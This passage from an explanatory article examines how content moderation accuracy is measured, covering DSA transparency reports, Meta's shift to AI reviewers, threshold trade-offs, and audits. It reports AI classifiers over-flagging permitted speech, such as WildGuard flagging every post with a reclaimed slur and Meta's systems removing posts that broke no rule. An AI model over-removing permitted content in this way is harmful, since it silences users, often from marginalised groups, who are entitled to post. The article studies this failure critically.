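Davy recounts that in 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that the company publish its precision and recall, and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Meta now publishes its precision, as described earlier, although Davy writes that it still doesn't. Davy also considers the accuracy indicators that platforms had published under the DSA "essentially meaningless". The standard form lists better measures but leaves the calculation to the platforms, so much of the criticism still applies.

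The form does count one kind of complaint about content that stayed up. If someone reports a post and the platform leaves it up, that person can complain, and the platform must publish how many of these decisions it reversed. These reversals are confirmed misses, but they cover only posts that someone noticed, reported and complained about, so they can't show how common misses are.

The first reports to use the new form cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of the eight largest social media platforms and found data quality problems in all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million people. Since even user numbers can be this doubtful, platforms that report recall should clearly describe the sample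 they used to measure it.

Trujillo and colleagues also collected 630 million "statements of reasons", the records that these platforms file in a public EU database when they restrict content or accounts. Every record describes a restriction, so the database has no entries for posts that moderation missed.

### Meta's switch to AI reviewers

Companies' own claims about accuracy can be just as hard to interpret. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors to review content. It said that in early tests, the systems found twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder reports that Meta planned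 to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they described some teams as having only half or two thirds of their former staff. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

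Both accounts could be true, because results can improve on average while getting worse in some languages. The employees also complained that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed, which a test of first decisions doesn't measure. But their criticism is weak evidence about how much the systems miss, because it is mostly about false alarms and rests on the impressions of unnamed staff.

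Meta's figures are more precise, but the statement gives no baseline for them. Finding 10% more violations than human reviewers would mean a recall of 55% if the reviewers found half of all violations, and 88% if they found 80%. The tests may also have covered only posts that some other system had already selected for review, which would exclude the posts that nothing flagged.

An overall gain can hide a loss on one kind of text. In spring, the classifier in the example caught 7,200 explicit and 400 implicit violations. A replacement that caught all 8,000 explicit violations and 360 implicit ones would find 10% more violations overall, but its recall for implicit ones would have fallen from 20% to 18%. Nothing suggests that this happened at Meta. The company expects language models to handle nuance better than older classifiers did, which is plausible given the results in earlier sections.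 Separate figures for explicit and implicit violations would show whether they do.

The tests may not describe the current system either. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta has also begun using AI to measure how common violations are, so any blind spots shared by the measuring and moderating models would also affect the published totals.

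### What the remedies cost

An operator who wants to catch more implied hostility can lower the threshold for flagging. Suppose this raises recall to 95% for explicit violations and 40% for implicit ones, and raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The operator can then add a second stage in which a slower model checks every flag. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. For the autumn messages, the results would be:

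| | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 4,800 | 990 | 48% | 83% |
| Lower threshold | 6,200 | 9,900 | 62% | 39% |
| Lower threshold and second stage | 5,580 | 495 | 56% | 92% |

The lower threshold alone catches 1,400 more violations but adds 8,910 false flags, about six for each extra violation. If people reviewed every flag at 30 seconds each, review time would grow from 48 hours to 134. The second stage removes most of the false flags, but it can't recover the 3,800 violations that never reach it. It also has to recognise the kinds of violation that the first stage often misses. If it kept 95% of the explicit violations but only half of the implicit ones, the whole system would catch 4,810 violations, almost exactly as many as with the original threshold.

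False flags affect some groups of users more than others. Some groups have reclaimed slurs, using them among themselves with pride or affection although outsiders use them as insults. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how nine systems handle reclaimed slurs, using 300 posts that each contained a slur for Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% counted as reclaimed. The systems were Perspective, four guard or moderation models and four general models, most of them from 2024.

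The guard model WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur. Across the systems, agreement with the community's judgement ranged from slightly worse than chance to a kappa of 0.30, and was generally lowest for the slur against Black people. Neither type of model was consistently better. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a post with a reclaimed slur stays up depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which system it uses.

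Some of this disagreement comes from the design of the test. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while WildGuard received only the post. Its developers also built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots.

A classifier can flag every harmless message that contains a reclaimed slur and still have a low overall false positive rate. If 5,000 of the harmless messages in the example contained reclaimed slurs and the classifier flagged all of them, its overall rate would still be only 0.6%.

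A lower threshold could add to these false alarms. OpenAI's moderation service often gave posts that reclaimed slurs high scores for hate or harassment, while many insulting posts with the slur for women scored close to zero for hate. A threshold low enough to catch those insults would also flag any post reclaiming a slur that scored above it.

More context might help a classifier separate reclaimed language from insults, but a better definition in the prompt helps only partly. When Chance and Chang added a note to the guard model ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for insulting ones, so it became more likely to miss real insults. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift that did not help the model tell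 the two apart, but the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, so the note may have helped slightly. For two of the general models, definitions made the labels worse.

A system that considers who is speaking needs information about the user, possibly including ethnicity or sexuality. Hartmann and colleagues want classifiers to accept details of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation. They acknowledge that storing such details creates a privacy risk for the people whom a loss of privacy would harm most.

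Random audits of unflagged messages count misses without adding false flags. In a sample of 10,000 unflagged messages, moderators in the example would find about 24 violations in spring and 52 in autumn, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Reading each sample would take about 83 hours, but with only 1,000 messages they would find about two and five violations, a difference that could easily be chance. About 48 of the 52 violations in the larger autumn sample would be implicit, so the audit would also show what kind of text the classifier misses. The developers could use those messages as training examples, which the old classifier had no part in choosing.

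Separate reporting by kind of text would correct the false fall in violations. In autumn, moderators confirm 3,600 explicit and 1,200 implicit violations among the flagged messages. Dividing each count by the recall for that kind gives

3,600 / 0.9 + 1,200 / 0.2 = 4,000 + 6,000 = 10,000

which is the true number. The moderators have to sort the violations they confirm, and the platform needs a recall figure for each kind, which it can estimate from audits. The figure for implicit violations matters most because it is so low. If the platform wrongly put it at 15%, the estimate would be 12,000 violations, and at 25% it would be 8,800. Either is closer to the truth than the 6,300 that results from applying the old overall recall of 76%.
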